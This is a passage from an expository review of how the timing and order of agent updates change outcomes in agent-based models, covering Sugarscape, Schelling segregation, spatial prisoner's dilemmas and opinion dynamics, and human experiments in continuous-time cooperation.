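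Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce these results in Sugarscape, a much larger program by Joshua Epstein and Axtell in which agents roam a landscape, gather sugar, breed, trade and fight. They switched off most of these behaviors and gave Sugarscape Axelrod's copying rule. Axelrod's program used random sequential updating, while Sugarscape used random order, and they left this difference in place because it seemed small.

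Eleven of twelve comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The exception was the 20-by-20 grid, where Axelrod's program produced an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape produced 9.23. When the researchers switched Sugarscape to random sequential updating, its average rose to 14.8, which was no longer significantly different from Axelrod's. They believe that giving each village the same number of turns spreads influence more evenly, so more villages end up alike.

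The 20-by-20 grid had fewer regions than the 10-by-10 grid under both schemes, so Axelrod's main finding held. The choice of scheme also mattered much less than some other assumptions. Letting 100 agents move around the landscape, instead of keeping them in place, reduced the average number of cultures from about 21 to 1.1.

The eleven matches are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. In five of them, every run of both programs ended with a single culture, so there was no variation in the outcome for the schedule to affect. Nine of the twelve comparisons also used only ten runs per program, and Axtell and colleagues point out that small samples make it easier to conclude that two models are equivalent.

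### Large firms and steady growth

In Axtell's model of firms, agents work in groups and choose how much effort to put in, trading income against leisure. When activated, an agent can change its effort, join another firm or start a new one. Groups produce more per unit of effort as they grow, but beyond a certain size any group becomes unstable, and every firm eventually declines.

Among real US firms, large ones grow more steadily than small ones. The model reproduced this closely under random sequential updating, with the standard deviation of firms' log growth rates roughly proportional to firm size raised to the power −1/6. Under random-order updating, the exponent was about +1/6, so large firms grew less steadily than small ones.

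If one firm is 64 times the size of another, the larger firm's growth varies half as much as the smaller one's under the first scheme and twice as much under the second, because the sixth root of 64 is 2.

Axtell's explanation is that equal turns speed up the collapse of large firms. Once a firm starts to decline, every employee gets a turn to look for a better job within the same period, and each departure gives the others more reason to leave. Under random sequential updating, about 37% of employees get no turn in a given period, so they stay and the firm shrinks more gradually.

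This is the most striking reversal outside games, but the comparison changed more than the number of turns each agent took. Axtell's random-order runs reshuffled only half of the list of agents each period, so some agents kept acting just after the same predecessors. Axtell warns that a persistent order can create false correlations between agents. Reshuffling the whole list each period would show how much of the reversal comes from equal turns alone.

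### Population swings in Sugarscape

Lawson and Park could not reproduce a chart in Epstein and Axtell's 1996 book on Sugarscape that shows the population swinging widely when agents both move and breed. They suspected the schedule was the cause, so they compared a common tick with random clocks.

On a 50-by-50 landscape with 400 agents at the start, the population in the ticking version kept swinging for as long as 25,000 units of time. With random clocks, the population was stable in nearly every run, but four of 100 random seeds, which determine the random numbers in a run, produced large swings. In one of those four runs, the population died out at about time 45,000. On a landscape four times as large, with 1,600 agents at the start, none of 100 seeds produced large swings with random clocks. On this larger landscape, the swings in the ticking version still persisted in most of the long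 runs.

The exact distribution of waiting times seems unimportant. Lawson and Park tried three alternatives to the exponential distribution, all with the same average wait, and got similar results. This suggests that the swings depend on agents acting in step, and that almost any irregularity in timing will damp them.

They also gave mating a random clock separate from the one for movement. The swings again shrank, and the average population was lower than when agents tried to mate each time they moved. But this experiment also added a gestation period, during which the parents could neither move nor mate again, so the lower population may not be due to the separate clocks.

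Lawson and Park conjectured that the swings in the book were an artifact of the schedule too. Their evidence is indirect, because they never reproduced the original chart under any schedule. The book doesn't give a formula for how much sugar each part of the landscape can hold, and the swings depend heavily on starting conditions. Kehoe (2017), in *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies*, wrote the first formal specification of Sugarscape and used it to identify the ambiguities that had made the model so hard to replicate. Kehoe also built the first version with truly synchronous updating.

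Ecologists study plant and animal populations with similar models, called individual-based models. In *Asynchronous and synchronous updating in individual-based models*, Thorbek, Caron-Lormier and colleagues (2008) compared the two kinds of updating in a deliberately simple model. The results differed, particularly when the population was dense and when the food chain had more levels. One likely reason is that individuals in a crowded model affect one another more often, so the order in which they act matters more.

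### Segregation and a prisoner's dilemma with births and deaths

In *Timing matters*, Radax and Rengs (2010) compared random-order with random sequential updating in two well-known models. The first was the segregation model from the first section, which Thomas Schelling used to show that mild individual preferences can produce strong segregation.

The simulations covered every level of tolerance, from agents who accept no neighbours of the other colour to agents who accept eight, with 100 runs of each case. In one version, discontented agents could move to any empty square on the grid, and in the other only to an empty square next to them. After 1,000 periods, the two activation schedules gave the same overall pattern in both versions for how often agents had moved and how many of their neighbours shared their colour. The numbers hardly differed when agents could move across the whole grid.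 With local moves, there were some small differences at higher levels of tolerance.

This null result is well supported, but it covers only two asynchronous schemes. Radax and Rengs point out that a synchronous version would need an extra rule for when two agents choose the same empty square.

Their second model was Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma. Agents wander over a grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with those they meet. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Successful agents have offspring, and unsuccessful ones die. Epstein used the model to argue that cooperation can persist even though agents have no memory of earlier games.

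Radax and Rengs varied two parts of the schedule. The first was again the choice between random-order and random sequential updating. The second was whether the program ran *by rule*, so that all agents moved, then all played, then all reproduced, or *by agent*, so that each agent did all three before the next one started. They tested the four resulting schedules in Epstein's five settings, with 100 runs each.

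| Setting | What is new in it | Effect of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents have no maximum age, and mutual cooperation pays 5 | Similar numbers of cooperators and defectors under all four schedules |
| 2 | Agents live for at most 100 periods | Clear differences in numbers when the program runs by agent |
| 3 | Mutual cooperation pays 2 | Large differences between random-order and random sequential updating, whether by rule or by agent |
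| 4 | Mutual cooperation pays 1 | Changing either part of the schedule leads to extinction in almost all runs |
| 5 | Mutual cooperation pays 5 again, and the mutation rate is 50% | The trend towards greater sensitivity breaks |

In setting 4, whether the population survives can depend on the schedule. Radax and Rengs think setting 5 differs from the trend because so much mutation masks all other effects. If so, the apparent robustness of setting 5 is not evidence that the original finding is sound.

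A separate replication of the same model suggests that the sequence of events matters as well as the order of agents. In *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing*, Radax and Rengs (2010) tested the effects of the updating method, the timing of events and the shuffling of agents. They concluded that modellers should document all such choices, especially the timing of events. They also found signs that the original model contained unstated assumptions.

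### How opinions spread

In opinion models, the order in which people speak can affect a listener's final opinion even within a single conversation. Suppose an agent hears two speakers and keeps a quarter of its original opinion. If it takes in both at once, each speaker gets a weight of 37.5%. If it listens to them in turn and moves halfway towards each, the first speaker gets a weight of 25% and the second gets 50%.

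Weimer and colleagues studied the advantage of speaking last in a model in which 1,000 agents repeatedly average their opinions until they agree. If the order of speakers is random, this advantage mostly cancels out. When the researchers made agents with lower opinions (on a scale from 0 to 1) speak later, the final consensus shifted clearly downwards, even when agents moved only moderately towards each speaker. They chose this extreme order deliberately, so the runs show how much a schedule could bias such a model, rather than how much the usual random order does.

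They then tested a *bounded confidence* model, in which agents listen only to those whose opinions are within a set limit of their own. Earlier studies had usually found that the population splits into two camps when the limit is 0.2 on the same scale. Weimer and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. When agents moved only slightly towards those they listened to, every schedule produced about two camps, as in the earlier studies.

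When agents made larger moves, the schedules gave different results. If each agent could hear everyone within its limit, the number of camps fell as the moves got larger, and most schedules eventually produced a single camp. Small groups at the extremes of the scale survived only under synchronous updating. If agents heard at most two others at a time, the number of camps rose at first.

The largest differences appeared when only two agents spoke in each step and up to 1,000 listened. The final consensus in the averaging model then varied far more from run to run, probably because the first speakers influenced almost everyone. Weimer and colleagues count the number of speakers and listeners as part of the schedule, but changing it also changes who influences whom, so this result is poor evidence about timing alone.

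Another model gives each agent opinions on two subjects. Agents whose opinions are close on both subjects move closer together, but an agent may move away from another if their opinions are close on one subject and far apart on the other. In populations of 1,000, random-order and random sequential updating led to almost the same number of extremists. Unequal update rates had a larger effect. Across nine combinations of settings, with 25 runs each, having extremists update more often produced the fewest extremists in five cases, and having moderates update more often produced the most in six. This is possibly because extra turns for extremists lead to more encounters that draw agents together, while extra turns for moderates lead to more that push them apart.

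Synchronous updating can also create cycles of opinion, much like those of the two copying agents in the first section. Bartlomiej Nowak, Grabisch and Sznajd-Weron studied a model in which everyone is connected to everyone else and some people are anticonformists, who react against the opinions of others. Under synchronous updating, whether opinions cycled depended strongly on the model's settings. The cycles disappeared under random sequential updating, and the share of people holding each opinion drifted much like a random walk.

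### Agents that collide

Turmites are simple agents that move around a grid and change the cells they visit. The best-known example, Langton's ant, turns one way on a white cell and the other way on a black one, flips the cell's colour and steps forward. With only one turmite, there is no order of activation to choose. When several share a grid, they alter one another's paths, which sometimes produces patterns that look like collaboration.

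Belgacem and Fatès, in *Robustness of Multi-agent Models*, kept the turmites' own rules fixed and tested three such patterns under nine variations, which combined synchronous or asynchronous updating with stricter or looser rules for turmites competing for the same cell. They traced how individual conflicts changed the way the whole system evolved, and concluded that the way agents update is a key choice alongside the agents' own rules. But Fatès notes in his survey that some of the phenomena they found, such as gliders (patterns that travel across the grid), withstood the changes in updating.

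When agents move simultaneously, two can try to enter the same cell, so a synchronous model needs a rule for conflicts that a one-at-a-time model can do without. If a researcher switches the updating scheme and adds such a rule, either change could explain a new result. To address this problem, Belgacem and Fatès varied both the updating scheme and the conflict rule in their turmite study.

The same schedule can have opposite effects on very similar models, even without movement or conflicts. Regular timers made one of Cornforth and colleagues' cellular automata look chaotic. Another, rule 146, was chaotic under synchronous updating, but with timers every cell eventually turned white and stayed white.

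### Are more complicated models more sensitive?

Radax and Rengs conclude from their two models that timing hardly matters in very simple models but has a large influence in even slightly more complex ones. Schelling's agents only move, while Epstein's also play and reproduce. Radax and Rengs also borrow a distinction between weak and strong interaction. An interaction is strong if one agent's ability to achieve its goal depends on what another agent does. They classify Schelling's model as weak and Epstein's, which relies on two-player games, as strong.

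Thorbek and colleagues found larger differences between activation schedules when the food chain had more levels. McCabe (2016), in *Communicating Sequential Agents*, extended an existing model of economic exchange and found that the schedule significantly changed the behaviour of the more complex version.

There is also reason to expect a connection because a model with more steps can be scheduled in more ways. Running by rule and running by agent are the same when each turn has only one step, but they differ when it has three, and those three steps can come in six orders. Radax and Rengs did not test these orders, but they suggest that Epstein's agents might just as plausibly reproduce before they play.

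Their five settings only weakly support the idea, however, because the number of steps is the same in all of them. Settings 3 and 4 differ only in the reward for mutual cooperation, yet the schedule matters much more in setting 4. A better explanation may be that a low reward leaves the population so close to extinction that a small disturbance can wipe it out. Similarly, in Nowak and May's model, the schedule mattered most where cooperators and defectors had nearly equal scores along their borders.

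Simple models can be sensitive too. Axelrod's villages do only one thing, and some of the most sensitive systems in the literature consist of two-state cells that follow a single rule. Fatès and Morvan found that a rule's apparent complexity did not predict its robustness. On present evidence, extra steps give a modeller more scheduling choices to check, but the number of steps doesn't predict whether those choices will matter. A proper test would add steps to a model while keeping it equally far from extinction or any other tipping point.

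### Do published cases exaggerate the problem?

Counting these cases would not give a reliable estimate of how common sensitivity is, because researchers did not choose the models at random. Lawson and Park examined the schedule because a replication had failed. Radax and Rengs wrote that their small differences in Schelling's model were "not very supportive of our argument", and then turned to a model in which they expected larger ones. To their credit, they published the null result, but another team might have left it out. Axtell reports that many comparisons show no difference, but he describes in detail only the two models in which he found one.

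The fairest estimates of how often the order of activation changes results come from studies that test every member of a defined family of models. Fatès and Morvan's tests and the survey of 1,681 two-player games described earlier both did this, and both found many robust cases. No comparable survey exists for larger agent-based models, and Weimer and colleagues found only a handful of studies of scheduling in such models.

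A model's sensitivity to activation order can also go unnoticed. McCabe reviewed the code of models in a popular online repository and found that most handle activation in much the same way. Software may encourage this. According to Radax and Rengs, the standard command in NetLogo, a widely used modelling program, applies random-order updating automatically, while random sequential updating takes extra work. A modeller who uses only the default will not discover that a result depends on it, and neither will anyone who replicates the model with the same software.

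## Which update scheme is the realistic one?

When a result depends on the update schedule, a modeller needs a reason to choose one schedule over another. Researchers have defended three positions. Huberman and Glance argued that agents without a common clock should update one at a time. Others reply that some systems do have a common clock, or behave as if they had one. A third group considers both one-at-a-time and fully simultaneous updating artificial, and would let some, but not all, agents update together.

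### The case for one at a time

The simplest argument for one-at-a-time updating is that if agents act at independent moments, the chance that two of them act at exactly the same instant is zero, as Saif and Gade note in summarising the criticism of Nowak and May. Pestelacci and colleagues add the physical argument that simultaneous updating would need a global clock, whereas real signals take time to travel. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012) repeat this argument in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*.

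The probability argument works only if actions are instantaneous and everyone sees them immediately. Suppose an agent has eight neighbours, everyone revises at random moments about once a day, and a change takes an hour to become visible. When the agent revises, the chance that at least one neighbour has revised in the past hour without the agent seeing it is 1 − e^(−8/24), or about 28%. If changes become visible after a minute, the chance is about 0.6%. Under one-at-a-time updating the chance is zero, which is a good approximation for the one-minute delay but a poor one for the one-hour delay.

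The finite speed of signals therefore counts against both fully synchronous and one-at-a-time updating. When a program updates agents one at a time, each agent can see the latest change immediately, which is no more physically realistic than a global clock.

### The case for a shared clock

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May defended synchronous updating by citing species that interact for a while and then reproduce. But a breeding season alone does not make the synchrony rate, α, equal to 1. In the biological reading of their model, the offspring of the most successful neighbour take over each site in every generation. An adult that survives the winter keeps its site, so that site skips an update. If a fifth of adults survive, regardless of their scores, α is 0.8, below Saif and Gade's threshold of about 0.87 for b = 1.83. In the disputed range of b, the defence therefore suits annual plants and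 insects whose adults nearly all die each year, but not longer-lived animals that breed in spring.

Some human systems follow a schedule that anyone can look up. An auction may open all bids at noon, for example, or a server may start a set of programs on the hour. Synchronous updating can also suit systems that have no such schedule. Saif and Gade mention that traffic models behave more realistically under synchronous updating, whereas asynchronous updating gives better results for physical systems in equilibrium.

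Synchronous updating is more realistic for a queue of cars at a traffic light, because each step stands for a driver's reaction time, which doesn't vary much from driver to driver. Suppose a car moves forward one cell whenever the cell ahead is empty. If all the cars update together when the light turns green, the first car moves but the second stays, because the cell ahead of it was occupied when the step began. The second car moves one step later and the third one step after that, so the movement spreads backwards along the queue, as it does on a real road. If the cars update one after another from the front, the whole queue moves off in a single step.

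### The case against both extremes

Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue that one-at-a-time updating is as artificial as full synchrony, for two reasons. Interactions take time and overlap, so the result of one is not available to others already under way. There is also no reason to assume that exactly one agent, or any other fixed number, is active at each moment. They prefer partial synchrony, under which the number of active agents varies from step to step.

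Their objections are sound, but partial synchrony has artificial features of its own. Time still advances in discrete steps, every agent has the same α, and an agent that has just acted is as likely to act again as one that has waited a long time. A modeller also has to choose a value for α, and Grilo and Correia concede that the timing of a real system is hard to know exactly.

The scheme is easier to defend as a test than as a description of reality. In one of their settings, with a moderately noisy strategy rule and b = 1.35, the share of cooperators at α = 0.1 was within about 2 percentage points of its value at α = 1. At α = 0.5 it was 23 points lower, a drop that comparing only α = 0.1 and α = 1 would miss. Such cases were uncommon, and the share usually moved in one direction as α fell.

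In many models the choice has no practical importance. Antonioni and Tomassini ran four kinds of game on 4,000-agent networks built to have tight clusters like those in real social networks. Under the replicator rule, synchronous and one-at-a-time updating gave very similar results. Where the two schemes give different results, the choice should depend on whether something prompts agents to revise together, and on how long a change takes to reach others compared with the time between revisions.

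### People on a grid

Those facts concern only timing, and a model can match them even if its agents choose in a way no person would. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, tested this by putting people in the place of Nowak and May's agents. They assigned 169 volunteers to the cells of a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose opposite edges joined up. In each round, every player chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection, and played that choice against all eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero, which corresponds to b = 1.43. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

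These players moved in rounds, following the global clock that Huberman and Glance had objected to. Cooperation nevertheless fell from above 50% to around 20% in about 25 rounds. It also stayed around 20% in a control phase, when the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours after every round, so a fixed position on the grid made little lasting difference. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the imitate-the-best rule on the same grid with the same payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or near 100%, depending on the starting state.

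Grujić and colleagues then checked whether the players had imitated their best-scoring neighbour. More than 70% of choices were consistent with this rule, but with only two options, many choices would match it by chance. To estimate how many, they moved each player's whole sequence of choices to a random position on the grid, and repeated this a thousand times. The real players matched the rule no more often than the shuffled ones, within statistical error. In questionnaires, nobody reported having copied the best neighbour. Grujić and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not strictly rule out such imitation.

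Most players instead followed a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting, having many cooperating neighbours made them no more likely to cooperate, and perhaps slightly less likely. A sizeable minority defected almost regardless of what others did.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a modelling paper, gave simulated players this mixture of behaviours instead of an imitation rule, and found that the network then neither helped nor hindered cooperation. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,229 people. They placed 625 on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network in which the number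 of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Simulations of imitating agents had suggested that the uneven network would be especially good for cooperation. In both groups, cooperation started at around 60% and settled near 30%, along almost identical paths. The players could see their neighbours' earnings, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next.

In both of these experiments, the same people played with fixed neighbours and then with changing ones, so what they learned in one phase could have affected the next. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* also compares spatial with non-spatial play, and reports no significant difference in cooperation levels or in how players revised their choices.

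A later experiment, reported in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), complicates the finding about imitation. In it, 144 people played 50 rounds in groups of 16, where each player had four neighbours. Eighty could see their neighbours' earnings and 64 could not. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both conditions. But players became more likely to switch as the gap between their own earnings and their neighbours' grew, and this effect was much stronger among those who could see the earnings.

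So people do seem to respond to others' success, although Grujić and Lenaerts caution that a large gap in success may simply provoke an emotional reaction. They suggest a pairwise comparison rule fits better than many alternatives. The version they mention resembles the replicator rule but lets agents occasionally copy a neighbour who did worse, which is one of the features that make a model sensitive to timing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model of real people would be robust to its update schedule.

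These experiments can't show which update schedule is right, since all the players moved in rounds. But they do show that a realistic schedule doesn't make up for an unrealistic strategy rule. Nowak and May's synchronous steps would accurately describe the timing of play in these experiments, yet their model would still get the level of cooperation wrong.

Cooperation may be low partly because players have to treat all neighbours alike. A player who wants to punish one defector must also defect against every cooperator nearby. According to *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), people have cooperated more in experiments that let them choose separately for each neighbour.

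### Pairs who can react at once

In a pair, a player can answer a defection without hurting anyone else, and the speed of the answer turns out to matter a great deal. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. They compared three conditions:

- In continuous play, players could switch between cooperation and defection whenever they liked, and saw the other's switches almost immediately.
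- In gridded play, the minute consisted of eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and players saw the other's choice only at the end of each round.
- In one-shot play, a single choice counted for the whole minute.

In every condition, two players who both cooperated for the full minute earned 10 points each, and a cooperator facing a defector earned nothing. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 practice games, for four combinations of the other two payoffs.

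| Temptation payoff | Mutual defection payoff | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In continuous play, the computer assigned the starting choices at random, so a quarter of pairs began in mutual cooperation. Of the others, 95% reached it, typically within three seconds. Most pairs then stayed there until the last few seconds.

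Defection did badly because the other player usually defected too within about 0.6 seconds. Under the payoffs in the second row of the table, a player who defects with 30 seconds left gains 8 points per minute until the other player reacts. If the other player then retaliates for the rest of the game, the defector loses 6 points per minute.

```
continuous:    gain = 8 × 0.6/60 = 0.08     loss = 6 × 29.4/60 = 2.94
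eight rounds:  gain = 8 × 7.5/60 = 1.00     loss = 6 × 22.5/60 = 2.25
```

Against a partner who would otherwise cooperate to the end, a player gains by defecting only in about the last second and a half of continuous play, but throughout the last two of the eight rounds in gridded play. With the payoffs in the bottom row, these periods lengthen to the last three seconds and the last four rounds. This helps explain why higher payoffs for defection destroyed cooperation in gridded play but barely reduced it in continuous play.

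In theory, cooperation should still unravel. If each player expects the other to defect near the end, each has a reason to defect slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea, building on work by the economist Roy Radner, reply that fast reactions make this race hardly worth running. A player who keeps cooperating until the other defects loses, compared with the best possible timing, at most

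```
(temptation + mutual defection − 10) × reaction time
```

where reaction time is a fraction of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4, this is about 0.12 points in continuous play and 1.5 points with eight rounds. Defecting far too early can cost several points. Players who don't mind missing a tenth of a point can therefore cooperate to the end, whatever they expect of their partner.

Friedman and Oprea used this reasoning, and some strong assumptions about when players stop cooperating, to derive a formula in which cooperation falls linearly as reaction time grows. They admit that other equilibria are possible. They tested the formula in new sessions that divided the minute into 2 to 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with 2 or 4 rounds. It rose as the rounds became shorter, staying close to the predicted line, and was near the continuous level with 60 rounds.

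The 60-round sessions also separate the effect of responding quickly from the effect of moving at different times, which continuous play combines. Players in these sessions chose simultaneously, once a second, yet they cooperated almost as much as players who could move at any time. Cooperation depended mainly on how quickly players could respond, and little on whether they moved at the same time. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Huberman and Glance, whose agents could not retaliate and so could not deter a defector by acting sooner.

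### Fixed and random endings

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues repeated the continuous game in Bologna with different payoffs and procedures. Players could switch about six times a second. In games fixed at 60 seconds, experienced players cooperated for a median of 91% of the time, within the range Friedman and Oprea had found.

They also ran 20-second games, and games that could end at any moment but lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average. The figures below are median cooperation rates over all 23 games that each person played.

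| Average length | Fixed ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

In the short games, a known ending led to more cooperation than an unpredictable one, although the gap in the means was smaller, at 63% against 52%. Pedro Dal Bó had found the reverse in 2005 in short games played in rounds. With experience, people who play a fixed number of rounds usually learn to defect earlier, but in the 60-second games the final breakdown of cooperation came about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and only 7 seconds before it in the last five.

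Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in short random games to slow learning. Some of these games ended within a second or two, before a cheated player could respond, so defectors were sometimes rewarded and took longer to stop defecting. In another condition, players faced the same varied lengths but knew each one in advance. Cooperation averaged 57%, about midway between the other two short conditions, so both the variation in length and its unpredictability seem to have mattered, though Bigoni and colleagues think the unpredictability mattered more.

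Continuous time does not always produce high cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues cite a four-person experiment in which continuous play raised contributions to a common fund by somewhat less. They also warn that their own players could see each other's actions perfectly. In theory, if players see only noisy signs of each other's actions, frequent moves can make cooperation impossible, because each quick reaction may be a response to noise.

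Even so, these experiments show that timing can be a real cause of an outcome. Friedman and Oprea kept the payoffs, game length and partner matching the same, and changed only how often players could respond. The median pair went from no cooperation to nearly 90%. If a modeller of such players chose the length of a round for convenience, the model could produce almost any level of cooperation, and that result would be an artifact unless the length matched how quickly real players react.

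## What changes when some agents act faster than others?

Friedman and Oprea's players could all react equally quickly, and in most of the models discussed so far, every agent gets the same number of turns, at least on average. But people, firms and programs often reconsider at very different speeds. A model can represent this by giving each agent its own update rate, λ. The outcome may then depend on which agents are fast, as it did in the opinion model with extremists and moderates.

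### Fast hubs and slow hubs

In many networks a few agents, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to cooperation when hubs update at a different rate from everyone else.

In their model, a cooperator pays a cost c and gives each neighbour a benefit b. An agent's payoff is the average benefit it receives from its neighbours, minus c if it cooperates. Each agent has a random clock with its own rate, and when the clock rings, the agent copies one of its neighbours, slightly favouring those with higher payoffs. In the main simulations, an agent copies a neighbour with a payoff of 5 1.05 times as often as one with a payoff of 0.

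Each run starts with one randomly placed cooperator and ends when all the agents have the same strategy. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would take over in one run out of N. The *critical benefit-to-cost ratio*, C*, is the value of b/c above which it takes over more often than that. Payoffs have so little influence that the difference is tiny, so Meng and colleagues ran each case ten million times. The networks had about 100 agents, with an average of six neighbours each. They included a regular lattice and a *scale-free* network, in which most agents have few links and a few have very many.

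| Update rate of an agent with k neighbours | Lowest C* | Highest C* |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (equal rates) | lattice | scale-free network |
| λ = 1/k (slow hubs) | scale-free network | lattice |
| λ = k (fast hubs) | lattice | scale-free network, higher than with equal rates |

The scale-free network goes from the worst of the four networks tested to the best when its hubs slow down. Its threshold falls below the average number of neighbours, which is roughly the threshold for an even network with equal rates. Making λ fall with a higher power of k slows the hubs further and strengthens the effect.

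Meng and colleagues explain the reversal with a network of two linked hubs, each surrounded by leaves, which are agents with no other neighbours. Suppose each hub has ten leaves, and everyone defects except one hub and the cooperating leaf it has just copied. Whenever another of that hub's leaves updates, it copies the hub, its only neighbour. Whether the hub keeps cooperating therefore depends on how many of its leaves update before it does.

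The table shows the average result, ignoring the slight influence of payoffs and assuming that the other hub still defects.

| Rates | Chance that a given leaf updates before the hub | Cooperating leaves when the hub next updates | Chance that the hub keeps cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 5.5 of 10 | 50% |
| Slow hubs (λ = 1/k) | 11/12 | 9.25 of 10 | 84% |
| Fast hubs (λ = k) | 1/12 | 1.75 of 10 | 16% |

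Cooperation must take over one hub, spread to its leaves, take over the second hub and spread to that hub's leaves to fill the whole network. When hubs update faster than leaves, cooperation usually fails at the second stage.

A slow hub protects defection just as well as cooperation, but cooperating and defecting clusters earn different payoffs. Slow hubs give clusters time to become uniform, so suppose one hub and all its leaves cooperate, while the other hub and all its leaves defect. When the defecting hub updates, it chooses between leaves that earn nothing and a cooperating hub that earns 10b/11 − c. When the cooperating hub updates, it chooses between leaves that earn b − c and a defecting hub that earns b/11. Both comparisons favour cooperation if b is more than 1.1 times c.

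### What the critical ratio measures

For any network and any set of update rates, Meng and colleagues derive the formula

```
C* = η(2) / (η(3) − η(1))
```

Each η is an average *coalescence time*. The coalescence time of two agents is how far back in time we must trace their strategies, from each agent to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that one had copied, and so on, until the two trails meet. The longer this time is, the less likely the two agents are to share a strategy. η(n) is the average for the agents at the start and end of a walk of n random steps along the links, where the chance of starting at an agent is proportional to its number of neighbours.

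Two agents who compete to be copied by the same neighbour are two steps apart, so η(2) reflects how likely a cooperator's rival is to be a defector, who avoids the cost. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away from it and its rival's neighbours are three steps away, so η(3) − η(1) reflects how much more likely the cooperator is than its rival to have cooperating neighbours, and so to receive the benefit. The more strongly cooperators cluster, the larger this difference and the lower the threshold C*. Update rates affect C* only by changing the coalescence times, which depend on them because a trail stays longer at an agent that seldom updates.

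For large networks, a simpler sum shows which way unequal rates push the threshold:

```
D = sum over linked pairs of [ (k_i − k_j) · (λ_i − λ_j) / (λ_i + λ_j) ]
```

Here k_i and λ_i are agent i's number of neighbours and update rate. C* is below the average number of neighbours when D is negative and above it when D is positive. A link between agents with 20 neighbours and 2 neighbours adds about −14.7 when λ = 1/k and +14.7 when λ = k. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, every term is zero, whatever the rates. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that drawing the rates from four very different distributions hardly changed C* on lattices but changed it a great deal on scale-free networks.

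Unequal speed alone therefore does not change this result. The network must also be uneven, and the effect depends on whether the well-connected agents are fast or slow. A modeller who gives every agent the average rate would miss this effect.

The result also helps explain why earlier studies that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors found that scale-free networks favour cooperation, even without slow hubs. Meng and colleagues argue that the strategy rule in those studies already made agents switch rarely, which gave hubs time to build cooperating clusters. When they ran the same kind of simulation with the death-birth rule and equal update rates, scale-free networks reduced cooperation. How often an agent changes its strategy depends on both its update rate and its strategy rule, so a rule under which hubs rarely switch can have the same effect as giving them a low update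 rate.

These results don't predict how people on an uneven network would behave. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' volunteers cooperated no more on such a network than on a grid. Meng and colleagues point out that the volunteers responded to how much their neighbours cooperated, whereas the simulated agents favour neighbours with higher payoffs. The finding is more directly useful to someone who can set the rates. Meng and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the rates with the lowest C* on a given network, and one intended use is autonomous machines. The algorithm also slows the hubs down.

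### Revising before the results are in

In Meng and colleagues' model, all agents play all their neighbours in every round, so even a very fast agent bases its choices on complete scores. In practice, someone who revises often may have little new evidence each time. Roca and colleagues studied this problem in a population without a network. In each cycle, the program draws s random pairs, one after another, and each pair plays once. The program then picks one agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to its earnings in those games, and the offspring replaces a random agent. All scores then return to zero.

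Their most surprising result is for a harmony game, where cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0.25, T = 0.75 and P = 0.01. Cooperators took over from almost any starting mixture when s was large, but defectors did when s was 1.

A population with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors shows how this happens. With s = 1, only the two agents who have just played can reproduce. In a quarter of cases both are cooperators, so a cooperator is certain to reproduce. In half of cases a defector has earned 0.75 and a cooperator 0.25, so the cooperator reproduces one time in four. The overall chance that a cooperator reproduces is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 37.5%. If everyone had played many games, cooperators would average 0.625 and defectors 0.38, and the chance would be about 62%.

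The high reward for mutual cooperation has no effect when s = 1, because two cooperators who earn it compete only with each other. Only S and T matter, and in all the social dilemmas T is larger than S. Selecting this quickly therefore works against cooperation in the other games too:

- In a stag hunt where cooperation normally wins if at least 49% of agents start as cooperators, the required share rose towards 100% as s fell.
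- In a snowdrift game where about 19% of agents would normally cooperate for a very long time, the cooperators soon disappeared when s was 1.

Few games are needed to restore the usual outcome. In the harmony game, the change came at two or three games per cycle, whether there were 10 agents or 1,000. Ten games gave practically the standard result, even though at most 20 agents in a population of 1,000 would have played. The stag hunt needed about 100 games. Roca and colleagues also checked that the reversal wasn't just due to most agents having no score. They gave every agent a basic chance of reproducing and found the same pattern in weaker form.

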